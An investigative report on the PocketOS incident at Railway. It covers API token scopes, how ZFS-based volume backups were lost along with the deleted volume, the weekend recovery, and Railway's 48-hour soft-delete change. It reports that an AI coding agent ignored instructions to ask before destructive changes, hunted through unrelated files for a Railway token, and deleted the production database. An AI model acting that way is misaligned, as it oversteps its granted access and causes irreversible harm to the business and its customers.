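Railway still offers the same three kinds of API token, but its current documentation explains them more clearly than the January version did. It says that selecting "No workspace" creates an account token, calls this "the broadest scope" and suggests uses for each type. Railway's guide for automated clients, available since August, advises customers to choose the narrowest token the task requires. The token page still doesn't mention an expiry date, a read-only option or a way to allow only some mutations.

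In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked in August for a read-only token because an agent might delete production data. Another user replied, in the accepted answer, that Railway had none, and recommended the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before making destructive changes. Crane had already reported that PocketOS's agent ignored such instructions.

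Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that Railway invalidated every user session and token on 21 October in response to an attack on its systems. Customers who still needed API tokens had to create new ones, and any forgotten token in an old file stopped working. This one-time reset did not give the new tokens an expiry date.

Two weeks later, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators could see every workspace token, who had created it and when, and revoke any that the team no longer needed. Until then, only the person who created a token could see or revoke it. Railway also began recording in the workspace's audit log when these tokens were created or revoked. The anonymous customer had asked years earlier that a whole team be able to see when someone created a token, but Railway gave this view only to administrators. The change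 covers only workspace tokens, and PocketOS's was an account token. The announcement does not mention new limits on what a token can do or expiry dates.

Some of Railway's newer controls don't apply to workspace tokens. In November, Railway's *Access groups* described a feature for larger customers that restricts which projects each employee can reach. A workspace token belongs to no employee, so it still reaches every project even when the restrictions are on. Railway tells customers to treat such a token as administrator access and to use a project token for work that needs only one project. For a job like PocketOS's, a project token would still let a program that manages web addresses delete the production database.

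## Where the backups were kept

If PocketOS had kept a recent backup out of the agent's reach, the deletion would have caused only a short outage. PocketOS had backups at Railway, but they disappeared from its account along with the volume. Crane concluded in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway had stored them in the volume itself.

### How volume backups work

At first Railway offered no way to back up a volume. In *How do you back up Railway Volumes*, the Railway employee Brody told jone8293 that the customer's own program would have to make the copies. Railway (2024) introduced backups on 1 November for Pro plan customers who switched the feature on, and called them a "reliable and secure method for protecting your data". It added scheduled backups two weeks later.

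A customer can now take a backup by hand or turn on any combination of three schedules:

| Schedule | How often | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Every 24 hours | 6 days |
| Weekly | Every 7 days | 27 days |
| Monthly | Every 30 days | 89 days |

With all three backup schedules turned on, a volume has about a dozen restore points, the oldest up to three months old. Customers cannot choose the hour of the backups. In *How do automatic backups ensure data integrity?*, Brody told Thaum that when a customer enables a schedule, Railway picks a random time for it.

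To restore a backup, the customer selects it in the dashboard. Railway creates a new volume from it and, once the customer approves, attaches that volume in place of the old one. The old volume stays in the project, detached. Railway allows restores only within the same project and environment, so a customer cannot load a production backup into staging to inspect it first. Customers also could not download a backup or have Railway send it to outside storage, according to *Volume Backups*, the forum thread in which Railway launched the feature.

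These limits made even a successful recovery awkward. In late 2025, antonioc-cl wanted to find lost information in several old backups (*How to efficiently accessing historical Railway PostgreSQL backup data?*). For each backup, that meant saving the current production database, restoring the backup in its place, exporting the data and putting the current database back.

### What a snapshot of 10 GB contains

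Volume backups are copy-on-write snapshots, which share unchanged data with the live volume and take up extra space only as the volume changes.

Suppose a database holds 10 GB of data. Its volume would need a capacity of at least 20 GB to be backed up manually, because Railway limits manual backups to half the volume's size. To take a snapshot, the storage system records which blocks, the small units in which a disk stores data, make up the volume at that moment. It doesn't copy the blocks, but it keeps them for as long as the snapshot exists. If the database then overwrites 1 GB, the system writes the new data to free space and leaves the old blocks unchanged.

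| | Live volume | Snapshot | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the snapshot | 10 GB, all shared | 10 GB, all shared | 10 GB |
| After 1 GB of changes | 9 GB shared, 1 GB new | 9 GB shared, 1 GB old | 11 GB |
| If the shared blocks are lost | 1 GB new | 1 GB old | 2 GB |

Railway charges for the snapshot's own 1 GB at the same rate as for the volume, so the customer pays for 11 GB rather than the 20 GB that two full copies would take. If the database had added 1 GB of new records without overwriting anything, the snapshot would have cost nothing, since it would not contain the new records.

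The price is low because the 9 GB that did not change is stored only once. If something destroys those blocks, the volume and the snapshot both lose them. The remaining 2 GB would be scattered fragments of the database's files, and the database could not start from them. A full second copy on another machine would have cost more but would still work.

### Were the backups in the same volume?

Crane relied on one line in Railway's documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." He called the line buried, which is somewhat fair because it appears in a short list of caveats at the end of the page.

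But wiping a volume erases its contents and keeps the volume, whereas the agent deleted the volume itself. Railway also offers different protection after each operation. When a customer replaced a production volume in May, the reply to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) was that a deleted volume had a 48-hour grace period, but that this would not help if the customer had wiped the volume.

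The caveat also gives only the result of wiping a volume, without the reason for it. At least three arrangements could make backups disappear with their volume:

- The backups share physical storage with the volume, as in the 10 GB example, and Railway destroys both together.
- The backups are on separate storage, but Railway deletes its records of them when it deletes the volume. The data might survive for a while with nothing pointing to it.
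- The backups are on separate storage and Railway still has its records of them, but the dashboard stops showing them to the customer.

Crane's line fits all three, but Railway's forum contained much better evidence for shared storage. About two months before the incident, Brody told Thaum that "Backups are just ZFS snapshots", and antonioc-cl had already attributed the same statement to him in 2025. ZFS is a storage system that manages disks in groups called pools. According to Oracle (2014), which maintains a version of ZFS, snapshots have no separate storage and take their space from the same pool as the original volume. Oracle's *Disk Space Accounting for ZFS Snapshots* describes the same sharing as the 10 GB example, in which the snapshot and the live copy share data until the live copy changes.

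ZFS also ties the deletion of a volume to the deletion of its snapshots. By default it will not destroy anything that has dependents, according to FreeBSD's *zfs-destroy* (2022), and snapshots are dependents, according to *zfs Administration*. To destroy the volume, an administrator has to either remove the snapshots first or tell ZFS to destroy them along with it. A rule that deleting a volume deletes its backups would follow naturally from this design.

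Other details point the same way. In April 2026, yestheboxer reported in *Redeploying a timescale image caused my volume to be wiped!* that a volume's device name, seen from inside a running service, began with "zd", the prefix Linux gives to ZFS volumes. In August, onepenguinstudio (2026) asked Railway to look for snapshots of a damaged volume. The employee sam-a replied in *CRITICAL DATA LOSS* that Railway had "checked the storage host directly", which is where one would look if snapshots were on the same machine as the volume.

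ZFS can send a copy of a snapshot to another machine, so Brody's statement does not rule out a second copy. But he did not mention one, and Railway's pricing would make little sense if every backup needed its own full copy of the data.

A ZFS snapshot exists beside the volume in the same pool, not as a file inside it, and depends on many of the same blocks. Crane was therefore slightly wrong about the location but mostly right about the consequence. His more careful phrase, "a copy in the same blast radius as the original", describes the arrangement well.

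### What Railway says happened to them

Abdelwahab writes that the API call carried out "a cascading delete on the model", and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In programming, a model is usually a type of record in an application's own database. Railway presumably has a record for each volume, linked to a record for each of its backups. A cascading delete removes the volume's record and the backup records linked to it. The dashboard would then have no backups to list, whether or not the backup data still existed.

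Taken alone, his explanation makes it more likely that the backups' records were deleted and their data remained, because "look unavailable" suggests that the backups were still there. But he doesn't say that they were, whether they were on separate storage, how long the data would have lasted without its records, or whether Railway could have reattached it.

His description of the fix suggests that the deletion affected more than the dashboard. Railway responded by "additionally delaying the delete on the backups themselves", so it must have been deleting the backups too. A few days after the incident, someone answering for Railway told document8n more bluntly, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that the company was "decoupling backups from volumes so a deletion can't take them with it". That would be unnecessary if a deletion had only hidden the backups.

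Both accounts could be true. Railway could have deleted its records at once, while the ZFS volume and its snapshots stayed on the disk until a later process removed them. In that case, the backups would have shared storage with the volume, disappeared from the dashboard immediately and remained recoverable for a short time. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is inferred from how ZFS works and a few sentences by Railway employees, and nobody has published what was on the disk that Friday.

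In mid-2026, a customer called char-perc asked in the thread *Backup security / reliability* where Railway stored its Postgres backups and whether the storage could survive a failed disk. Railway's support bot replied that the company did not disclose this. char-perc said that clients expected a technical explanation, and another participant suggested upgrading to the enterprise plan to get one. Akamai, by contrast, says in its *Backups FAQ* that it keeps customers' server backups on separate hardware in the same data centre.

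### The offsite "disaster backups"

Abdelwahab says that Railway makes its own "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has set up any backups. He says Railway stores them offsite in case of a hardware failure, a natural disaster or the loss of a data centre.

This must have surprised some of Railway's customers, because the company's support had told them two weeks earlier that it had no such backups. One of them, yestheboxer, had lost about 5 GB of data after redeploying a database and asked whether Railway had snapshots from before 9 April. "We do not maintain infrastructure-level snapshots of volumes," sam-a replied, and said the "only recovery path" was a backup the customer had made. On 14 April, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, asked the same question about three months of production data and got the same answer from the support bot.

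If a disaster backup is not a snapshot but another kind of copy, such as a replica in another building, sam-a's first sentence would be accurate. The claim about the "only recovery path" would still be wrong, because an offsite replica is another path. Support staff may not have known about the disaster backups, or Railway may not have made them available to customers who had damaged their own data.

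Railway's official position became something like the latter. In May, docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after running a command that destroyed a business's bookings, customer records and financial data. docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. According to the accepted answer, PocketOS had suffered an "infrastructure level event", for which Railway maintained safeguards, whereas this customer had run a valid command inside a database that was still working.

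This explains which cases Railway will help with, but not why. An offsite copy from the night before would contain the missing tables no matter how the customer lost them. Either Railway has a policy against using disaster backups for such losses, or it updates the copies so often that they soon contain the same damage. docrocket-mad accepted the distinction but thought the post had "created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

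onepenguinstudio's case is harder to fit. The customer had lost a list of wedding guests and blamed an outage in Railway's western US region. sam-a doubted this, because the file had last changed two hours before the outage began. But sam-a also wrote that there was "no earlier copy to restore from", which conflicts with a promise to keep offsite copies of everyone's data. onepenguinstudio was on the free plan, so the disaster backups may not cover free accounts. It is also possible that sam-a looked only for snapshots. Abdelwahab does not say which plans the disaster backups cover, how often Railway makes them or how long it keeps them.

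A customer therefore cannot plan around disaster backups. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, recommends three layers of protection and does not include disaster backups among them. It says that only copies exported elsewhere will survive if someone deletes a volume.

### Which failures could volume backups survive?

Crane writes that volume backups protect against "zero failure modes that actually matter". He lists those modes as corruption, accidental deletion, malicious action and infrastructure failure, but not bad queries.

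A bad query is a command that changes or deletes the wrong records. Volume backups protect well against this, because the snapshot keeps the old blocks when the database overwrites or discards them. If docrocket-mad had turned on daily backups, the business would have lost at most about a day of bookings. antonioc-cl was using volume backups to look for lost information, and complained that this was inconvenient but not that the backups were useless. For many small companies, a mistaken command or a faulty software update must be at least as likely as losing a disk.

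Thaum had worried that a snapshot might catch the database halfway through a write. Brody replied that in years of support work he had never seen this cause trouble. That is plausible, since a ZFS snapshot captures the whole volume at one instant. Restoring a database from it is much like restarting one after a power cut, which databases are designed to handle.

Whether a snapshot protects against corruption depends on the cause. If a faulty program writes bad data into the database, an earlier snapshot still contains the good data, but someone has to notice before it expires. With only the daily schedule, they have six days. If the disk damages blocks that the volume and the snapshot share, the snapshot is damaged too. ZFS can repair this damage when the pool holds redundant copies, but Railway would not tell char-perc whether its pool did. Crane therefore overgeneralized when he put all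 corruption on his list.

He was right about deletion, since Railway states in its Postgres guide that backups protect against "data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself". The 48-hour delay protected customers from accidental deletion. In 2025, augmentimpact worried in *Project backup* that human error could remove a project with all its volumes and their backups. The reply was that Railway let customers undo deletions for 48 hours, so they had "kinda 'built in' backups". Abdelwahab promoted the same delay in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, as Railway's answer to tools that destroy production systems in an instant.

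That arrangement was reasonable for someone using the dashboard, because the backups protected against bad data and the delay protected against volume deletion. But the API's volumeDelete call had no delay, so a customer who relied on both protections could lose both with one request.

Someone who stole a suitable token could do deliberately what the agent did by mistake. A backup is safe from a stolen token only if the token cannot reach it or the storage blocks its deletion until a fixed date. Volume backups met neither condition in April. Credential theft from Railway was a realistic risk. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) describes the October attack, in which an outsider may have read customers' environment variables, the settings where developers often store passwords and API keys. The misuse it reports involved keys for AI services, but a Railway token stored in the same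 place could have exposed its owner's databases and their backups.

Snapshots in the volume's own pool would also be lost with the data centre. In spring 2026, ceoworks-kamalkapur asked in *Backup for DR* how to keep backups in a second region and learned that Railway could not copy them there and had no plans to. ceoworks-kamalkapur called the feature "half baked". Railway's disaster backups are meant for the loss of a data centre, but the customer would have to depend on Railway to restore them.

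### Warnings since 2024

Railway knew about the weakness from the beginning. In a Q&A in its launch thread, it answered the question of how backups would help a customer who deleted the volume, service or project. "It doesn't," the company wrote, advising customers not to delete a volume if they wanted to keep their data. This warning is much clearer than the caveat Crane found, and it covers deletion as well as wiping. But Railway put it in a forum thread, while announcing the same feature in its changelog with the words "Say goodbye to data disasters".

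In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (2025), tlonny reported often wiping volumes in a test environment and feared wiping production by accident, "only to discover backups are gone too". One participant had run into the same problem and replied that protecting the backups did not seem possible. Another suggested a ready-made program that exports the database to outside storage. A third, rayrift, thought that Railway's simple interface made it too easy to delete a production database, and wanted Railway to require a second authentication step for deletion.

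tlonny and augmentimpact both had human error in mind. Neither mentioned an AI agent, and the failure they described didn't need one. A person who confused test with production could cause it, and so could a script with the wrong identifier.

The advice to export data elsewhere was sound, but it was somewhat at odds with how Railway presented itself. Customers chose the company so that they would not have to manage infrastructure. When another user gave document8n the same advice after the incident, document8n objected to having to find a second provider to "backup my backend provider" and proposed keeping the copies in a storage bucket in the same Railway project. Railway replied that such a bucket is "not a real backup if something takes the whole project down". By that standard, a snapshot that disappears with its volume is not a real backup either, as Crane had more or less written.

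### Why PocketOS's other copy was three months old

While Railway was investigating, Crane restored PocketOS from a three-month-old copy. He calls it "our most recent recoverable backup" but does not say what kind of copy it was, where he had kept it or why he had nothing newer.

The copy's age is close to the 89 days for which Railway keeps a monthly backup, but this is probably a coincidence. Crane says that every backup of the volume disappeared with it, including any monthly ones, so the copy must have been somewhere else. It could have been an export that someone made before a risky change, a copy of production data in another environment, or an old volume left over from an earlier restore. A regular export that stopped working in January would also explain the age, and a company can easily miss that kind of failure until it needs the file.

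How often PocketOS made volume backups is also unknown. Some must have existed, because Crane writes that the deletion took "all volume-level backups" and Abdelwahab writes that they then appeared unavailable. docrocket-mad believed that the company had not configured any backups and attributed this to Abdelwahab's post, but the post does not say it. If PocketOS had turned on the daily schedule, it would normally have had a snapshot less than a day old when the agent sent its request. Crane may have considered that enough. He writes that Railway markets volume backups as a way to keep data safe, and that most customers with production data there do not realise how little protection they have.

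A nightly export to outside storage, such as the one recommended to tlonny the year before, would have cut the gap from three months to a day. The agent would have had to be unable to find the export's credentials, since an agent that searches unrelated files for a Railway token might also find the password to the backups.

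## How the data was recovered

PocketOS got its data back on the evening of Sunday 26 April, about two days after the agent deleted it. The restoration took an hour at most, and nobody has explained why it did not begin sooner.

### From Friday afternoon to Sunday evening

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane posted a public message on X to Cooper and to "Mahmoud", whom he calls Railway's head of solutions. This was almost certainly Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who wrote the company's account the following week. Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane does not say when Cooper replied, but he quotes the reply in his long post on Saturday, so Cooper must have known something about the loss by then.

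| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane alerts Railway on X within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on an old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane writes that Railway still cannot give him a yes or no on recovery |
| Sunday 26 April, evening | Cooper steps in, Railway restores the data and Crane announces it on X |
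| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account |

Press reports disagree on some of these dates. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday. But Crane's own post, written on Saturday, dates the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", which would be Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a page in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also gives 24 April.

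Leib says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's message dated Monday 27 April. Both are probably right, because Sunday evening in the United States is already Monday in Europe.

Accounts also differ on how long the restoration took. Crane told The Register that Railway restored the data within an hour of Cooper stepping in, and said elsewhere that it took 30 minutes. Cooper told ABC News that it took 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane. Neither figure includes the time before that.

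Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and several other reports misleadingly describe a "30-hour outage". The 30 hours Crane gave ran from the deletion to the writing of his post. By then PocketOS was already working again on old data, so the full outage was shorter. But the company was without its recent data for between 48 and 60 hours, until Sunday evening.

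### Running on a three-month-old copy

The copy that PocketOS restored in the meantime had no reservations or new customers from the previous three months. Crane's customers could use the software again, "with significant data gaps", and kept rebuilding their bookings, partly from the records of Stripe, the company that handled their payments. This was slow because a payment record shows who paid and how much, but may not show which car the person booked.

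Rental companies that had joined PocketOS within the previous 90 days no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Recovering the missing accounts presumably solved most of this, but PocketOS would then have had two databases to merge. The recovered one contained data up to Friday afternoon, while the temporary one held any bookings taken over the weekend and older bookings that people had re-entered by hand. Crane has not described how PocketOS merged them or how long it took.

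Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored it "apparently in full". Neither says who checked or how. Crane said only that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)". He had been quick to list Railway's failures on Saturday, so he would probably have mentioned any serious gap in the recovered data. He has not published a figure for lost business or said whether any customers left.

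Some accounts still describe the data as gone. Computing writes that the deletion wiped out "months of important consumer data". An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. These descriptions match what Crane believed on Saturday, but they were out of date by Sunday night, and the OECD's entry is dated Monday. Tom's Hardware also reported the loss at first, then published its article on the recovery.

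Crane does not seem to have pursued his threat of legal action. On Saturday he wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers and was "documenting everything". In his recovery message he said he had "always LOVED" Railway's service and wanted to work with the company on its tools, and Cooper told ABC News that they were doing so. Neither side has announced a claim or a settlement.

### What did Railway restore the data from?

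Railway has never said how it recovered the data. Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup, the ones customers set up and Railway's own offsite disaster backups, and says that Railway recovered the database, but he does not say whether the recovery used either kind. Cooper likewise told ABC News that Railway keeps both kinds and that it had restored the data, without saying which kind it used.

There are three plausible sources:

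- an offsite disaster backup;
- one of PocketOS's own volume backups, if the deletion had removed it from the dashboard but left its data on the disk;
- the deleted volume itself, if Railway's storage system had not yet reused the space.

The natural reading of Abdelwahab's post is that the data came from the offsite copy, because he introduces the disaster backups as protection "regardless of whether the user configures a backup". But he also says that PocketOS's own backups only looked unavailable, which suggests the data came from those instead.

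His claim that the customer got back "all their data" suggests the third source. A daily copy would have lacked any bookings taken between the last copy and the deletion on Friday afternoon. The volume itself would have had everything, as would an offsite copy that Railway updated continuously. But he may have used "all" loosely in a company blog post, and might not have thought a few missing hours worth mentioning after a weekend in which three months of data were missing.

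The source of the recovered data matters to other customers because an offsite backup would still be there after a long investigation, while data left on a disk after a deletion survives only until something overwrites it. If the recovered data came from the disk, PocketOS was lucky that it was still there after two days.

### Why did it take two days to begin?

On Saturday Crane could think of two explanations for Railway's hedging. Either the answer was no and the company was working out how to tell him, or it had no way to recover data at that level and was "scrambling to construct one". The recovery ruled out the first. The second may be partly true, because Railway could have had a copy of the data without having a procedure for returning it to a customer.

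A more ordinary explanation is Railway's support policy. In early April, before the incident, a customer asked in *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume* whether Railway could restore an older version of a volume, or of a single file, to a separate location. The one-sentence answer said that "we do not offer data recovery for user-initiated actions". The PocketOS deletion was an authenticated request from a customer's own computer, so an employee who applied that rule would have refused to help. Making an exception might have required someone as senior as Cooper.

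Support staff may also not have known that a recovery was possible, to judge by what they had told other customers earlier that month.

Most of Crane's 30 hours fell on a Friday night and a Saturday, although he complains that Railway had had "over a working day". In 2025, after kareemabbas1 complained that urgent posts went unanswered for days, the Railway employee Brody gave a target of one business day for high-urgency threads about the platform (kareemabbas1, in *Pro plan estimated response time*). If that target still applied, and PocketOS was on the same Pro plan, a response to a request made on Friday afternoon was not due until Monday.

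Publicity may also explain the recovery. Crane's post spread widely on X between Saturday night, when Railway had no answer, and Sunday evening, when it restored the data. The customer who had lost a database through the same API call on 13 April got no such attention and was told only that the deletion was permanent.

Crane later described Cooper's response more kindly, saying that "the moment he found out, he stepped in fast". This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's earlier reply on X. Perhaps Cooper answered a short message on Friday without realising how serious the loss was, and learned only on Sunday that nobody had fixed it. His post on Monday referred to the incident "we saw yesterday", which is consistent with that explanation.

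Railway has not confirmed any of these explanations. It has also not said what its engineers were doing on Saturday. They may have spent the day finding and testing the data, with Cooper's half hour covering only the last step, so the short restoration time does not show that the company could have done the same work on Friday.

### Can other customers count on it?

Railway had carried out what it called a disaster recovery before, in mid-2025. An employee apologised to a customer, jsj3473, because "we have placed your volume into an incorrect state", and asked the platform team to start the recovery. The team produced a volume named data-recovery, but its records ended on 24 April and the customer needed records from the following two months.

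A copy that old would be alarming if it were typical of Railway's disaster backups. But the team may have recovered the wrong volume. Another participant asked whether jsj3473 had restored a backup before the fault, which would have created a new volume and left the old one behind. Either way, Railway was willing to try to recover the data when the fault was its own.

After the PocketOS incident, customers began asking Railway for the same help, but the answers were discouraging. On 13 May, reypetch (2026) reported in *I experienced critical data loss today and need urgent help* that a database of more than 670 recipes had reverted to its original 157 after several redeployments, and asked for any "infrastructure-level snapshots". Railway passed the thread to its community of users, who had no way to check for snapshots.

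A week later, a PostgreSQL database crashed during an outage that affected Railway's services in every region. When it restarted, about a day of data was missing. In *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, Railway's support bot linked the crash to the outage but said that Railway had no internal snapshots unless the customer had turned on backups, and that it could not recover the data.

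This case is the hardest to reconcile with Abdelwahab's post. Railway later justified refusing one customer by saying that its safeguards were for infrastructure failures, and a platform-wide outage is surely one of those. The bot may have been wrong, since it was repeating a general statement about databases that Railway does not manage for its customers, but a customer who receives that answer cannot tell whether it is correct.

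In the thread *Databases lost*, from about June, another customer asked Railway about recovering MongoDB and Redis databases lost after what the customer described as an incident on Railway's side. The customer asked whether the original volumes still existed internally, whether Railway had made any temporary snapshots, and whether it could reattach the old volumes in read-only form. Only Railway's engineers could answer these questions, and the customer asked for a human engineer to check before the company closed the case.

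By September the bot was stating the limit more precisely. In *Volume data loss*, pernorrgren reported that the users and courses tables in a live application were empty, admitted never setting up backups, and asked whether Railway kept any copy that did not appear in the dashboard. The bot replied that the volume was healthy and held about 1 GB, so the loss must have happened inside the database. It said Railway could not provide recovery from "this type of in-place data loss".

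PocketOS lost a whole volume whose contents were sound until the deletion, while most of the later customers still had their volumes but with the wrong data in them. If Railway recovered PocketOS's data by reattaching something it had not yet erased, the same method would not have helped pernorrgren. An offsite copy from before the loss would have helped both.

A customer, char-perc, asked whether backups could vanish at any time and was told they "won't be lost or deleted at any time". When char-perc asked how Railway ensured this, the reply gave no explanation but added the condition that the customer must have an active plan.

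### What Railway promises about recovery

Among other demands, Crane called on companies in the industry to publish recovery SLAs. An SLA, or service level agreement, is a contractual promise about a service, often with compensation if the provider breaks it. A useful recovery SLA would specify how quickly the provider will restore lost data and how old the restored copy may be.

Railway publishes neither figure. About a month before the incident, an employee told bpsystem in *SLA that Railway offers* that the Pro plan had no SLA. Customers spending $5,000 a month could get Business Class, which comes with service level objectives, or targets, and enterprise customers could negotiate a contract.

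The Business Class targets that Railway listed in 2025 are for acknowledging a problem, and the target for an outage is one hour at any time of day or night. With that service, Crane might have had an engineer's attention on Friday evening, but the recovery could still have taken two days.

Railway's *Enterprise* advertises more for enterprise customers, including a one-hour support response and a 99.99% SLA, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year if it measures annual uptime. Railway says its enterprise agreement covers response times and platform uptime, with caps on damages. An uptime promise would probably not have applied to PocketOS, because Railway's platform was working normally that weekend and carried out the deletion exactly as requested. A large customer could perhaps negotiate a recovery time privately.

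For other customers, Railway's *Use Cases* says that databases come without an SLA, and advises setting up backups and practicing restoring them. It also recommends point-in-time recovery, which continuously records a database's changes so that the customer can return it to a chosen moment. Since September, Railway has let customers do this for PostgreSQL with one command, for example to restore the database as it was 30 minutes earlier. The restored data goes into a separate service and the original is left unchanged, so a customer whose database still runs but has lost records could compare the two before switching over. This works only if the customer turned the feature on before the loss.

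## What Railway changed, and what it left in place

Railway changed volumeDelete within four days of the PocketOS deletion. The server now keeps the volume for 48 hours before erasing it, but the mutation still needs only a valid token and the volume's identifier. An agent with the same token could send the same request, and the data would be erased two days later unless somebody cancelled the deletion. Such a deletion is therefore still possible, although Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward" and Tom's Hardware took him to mean that it was no longer possible.

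### The new deletion, step by step

When a program calls volumeDelete on a volume that holds data, Railway's server now:

1. checks the token and replies `true`, as it did before;
2. schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours;
3. freezes the volume, so that attaching it, detaching it and browsing its files no longer work normally;
4. emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators;
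5. erases the volume when the 48 hours end, unless an administrator has used the link to cancel the deletion.

Railway's support bot described the freeze and the link in a July 2026 forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The bot said the link returns the volume "to its original state".

Railway also delays deletion of the volume's backups. Abdelwahab does not say how long that delay lasts or whether restoring a volume brings its backups back, though it presumably does.

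Railway patched the API in the days just after the incident. Around 27 April, the Railway employee Brody told sungkhum that the company had given the mutation the same grace period as the dashboard. Abdelwahab wrote on Tuesday 28 April that the API deleted volumes immediately "until this week", so Railway probably made the change between Sunday and Tuesday. It announced the change to all customers on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), which begins, "One `curl` shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database".

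Railway did not correct all of its documentation. In August, its guide to managing volumes through the API still warned that deleting a volume was permanent and did not mention the 48-hour recovery window. The old warning may make developers more careful about deleting volumes, but it could also lead those who have already deleted one to believe they can't restore it.

Abdelwahab also writes that the API now has "instant undo". Customers can undo a deletion made through the API, but only from the emailed link or the dashboard. The guide lists no mutation for undoing a deletion, and the command-line tool has no command for it. In spring 2026, injung reported in *Cannot restore my volume* that nothing happened after trying to restore a volume from the email, but then found a way to restore it in the dashboard's activity feed.

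### How the delay has worked

In an early case on 5 May, shawn-gay (2026) reported in *Postgres DB Recovery* that they had deleted the wrong database volume a few minutes earlier. They believed it was permanently gone and asked whether Railway had a snapshot. The bot pointed them to the restoration link, and they marked the thread as solved the same day. In April, antjanlaban, a customer in much the same position, had learned that the deletion was final.

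The reply `true` has caused confusion because the volume stays in the customer's list for two more days. In August, meirelon tried to remove a leftover volume of about 116 MB, found it still listed, and tried other methods. After five attempts in all, the bot explained that the volume was already in its 48-hour window. meirelon suggested that Railway replace "deleted" with something like "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

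*Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026), from the same month, describes six attempts to delete another leftover volume. In one, Railway's own agent staged the removal in the dashboard, and alfer-svg had to type the volume's name before applying it. The unwanted volume was called postgres-volume-R-MM, and a live production database in the same project used one called postgres-volume. Deleting the same volume again does no obvious harm, but each attempt is another chance to pick the wrong one. A coding agent that receives `true` and then finds the volume still listed has the same reason to try again, perhaps with a more drastic method.

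The command-line tool shows pending deletions, with the date in red. In version 5.6.1 of Railway's code, programs that ask for structured output also get a field called `isPendingDeletion`. The delete command still prints only that the volume is "deleted". meirelon was using a later version, so the date was probably on the screen, but it was evidently easy to miss.

Freezing the volume has also misled people. The customer who opened the July thread had accidentally deleted a development database's volume and tried to recover it by attaching it to another service. The tool reported success and listed the volume as attached and "Ready", with the deletion date below, but every attempt to read its files failed. The customer gave the data up as lost, although Railway had emailed a link that could have restored it.

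The case in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* is more worrying. In August, egartei5 accidentally deleted a production PostgreSQL service, created a new one and attached the old volume to it. This time the volume worked, and the customer's website came back online. But Railway still planned to erase the volume on 12 August. The bot told egartei5 to cancel the deletion with the emailed link, got no answer, and later closed the thread. The outcome is unknown. A customer who had not noticed the date could have repaired the website and then lost its database a day or two later. Railway could prevent this by either refusing to attach a volume that is scheduled for deletion or cancelling the deletion when the volume is attached.

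Nobody can shorten the 48 hours. The bot told alfer-svg that staff could not speed up the deletion. The wait sometimes causes problems. In May, a customer on the free plan wrote in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that an old volume still counted towards the plan's limits, so Railway would not deploy a new copy of the same program. The customer was told that users could not force the deletion. injung could not reuse a deleted volume's name either.

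The delay that prompts these complaints is also a useful protection. If customers could ask Railway to skip it, an agent or a thief with their token might be able to ask too.

### PocketOS under the new rule

If Railway had made the change a week earlier, the agent would have sent its request on the afternoon of Friday 24 April and received `true`. PocketOS's software would have stopped working because its database could no longer use the volume. Railway would then have emailed the workspace's administrators, presumably including Crane, who in the real incident knew about the deletion within ten minutes. He could have used the link to restore the volume, with every booking up to that afternoon, without needing an answer from Railway's engineers. His customers would have had their records when the rental counters opened on Saturday.

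The outcome depends on Crane knowing about the link. If he had waited for Railway to act, as he had to in April, the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon, a few hours before Cooper stepped in that evening. Railway might still have recovered the data by whatever method it actually used, but the delay would no longer have guaranteed recovery.

PocketOS was likely to notice a deletion quickly because its customers used the database all day. Even if Crane had missed the email, customers would have complained on Saturday morning, with more than 24 hours of the 48-hour delay left. But a company might not notice for weeks that a volume of old invoices or archived photographs was gone, so the delay would do little to protect that data if nobody read the email.

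### What the delay does not cover

Railway wrote in its blog post that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". The changelog mentions only volumes, and the company's documentation suggests that this narrower claim is correct.

| Action | Time to undo it |
|---|---|
| Deleting a volume | 48 hours |
| Wiping a volume | None documented, and the volume's backups go too |
| Deleting a single backup | None documented |
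| Deleting records or tables inside a database | None |
| Deleting a project | 48 hours according to Abdelwahab, none according to the command-line documentation |

In December 2026, Railway still warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", the line Crane had quoted in April. Railway said after the incident that it was separating backups from volumes. If that work is finished, it does not protect backups when a volume is wiped. However, the API guide does not list a mutation for wiping, so wiping a volume with a script may be harder than deleting one.

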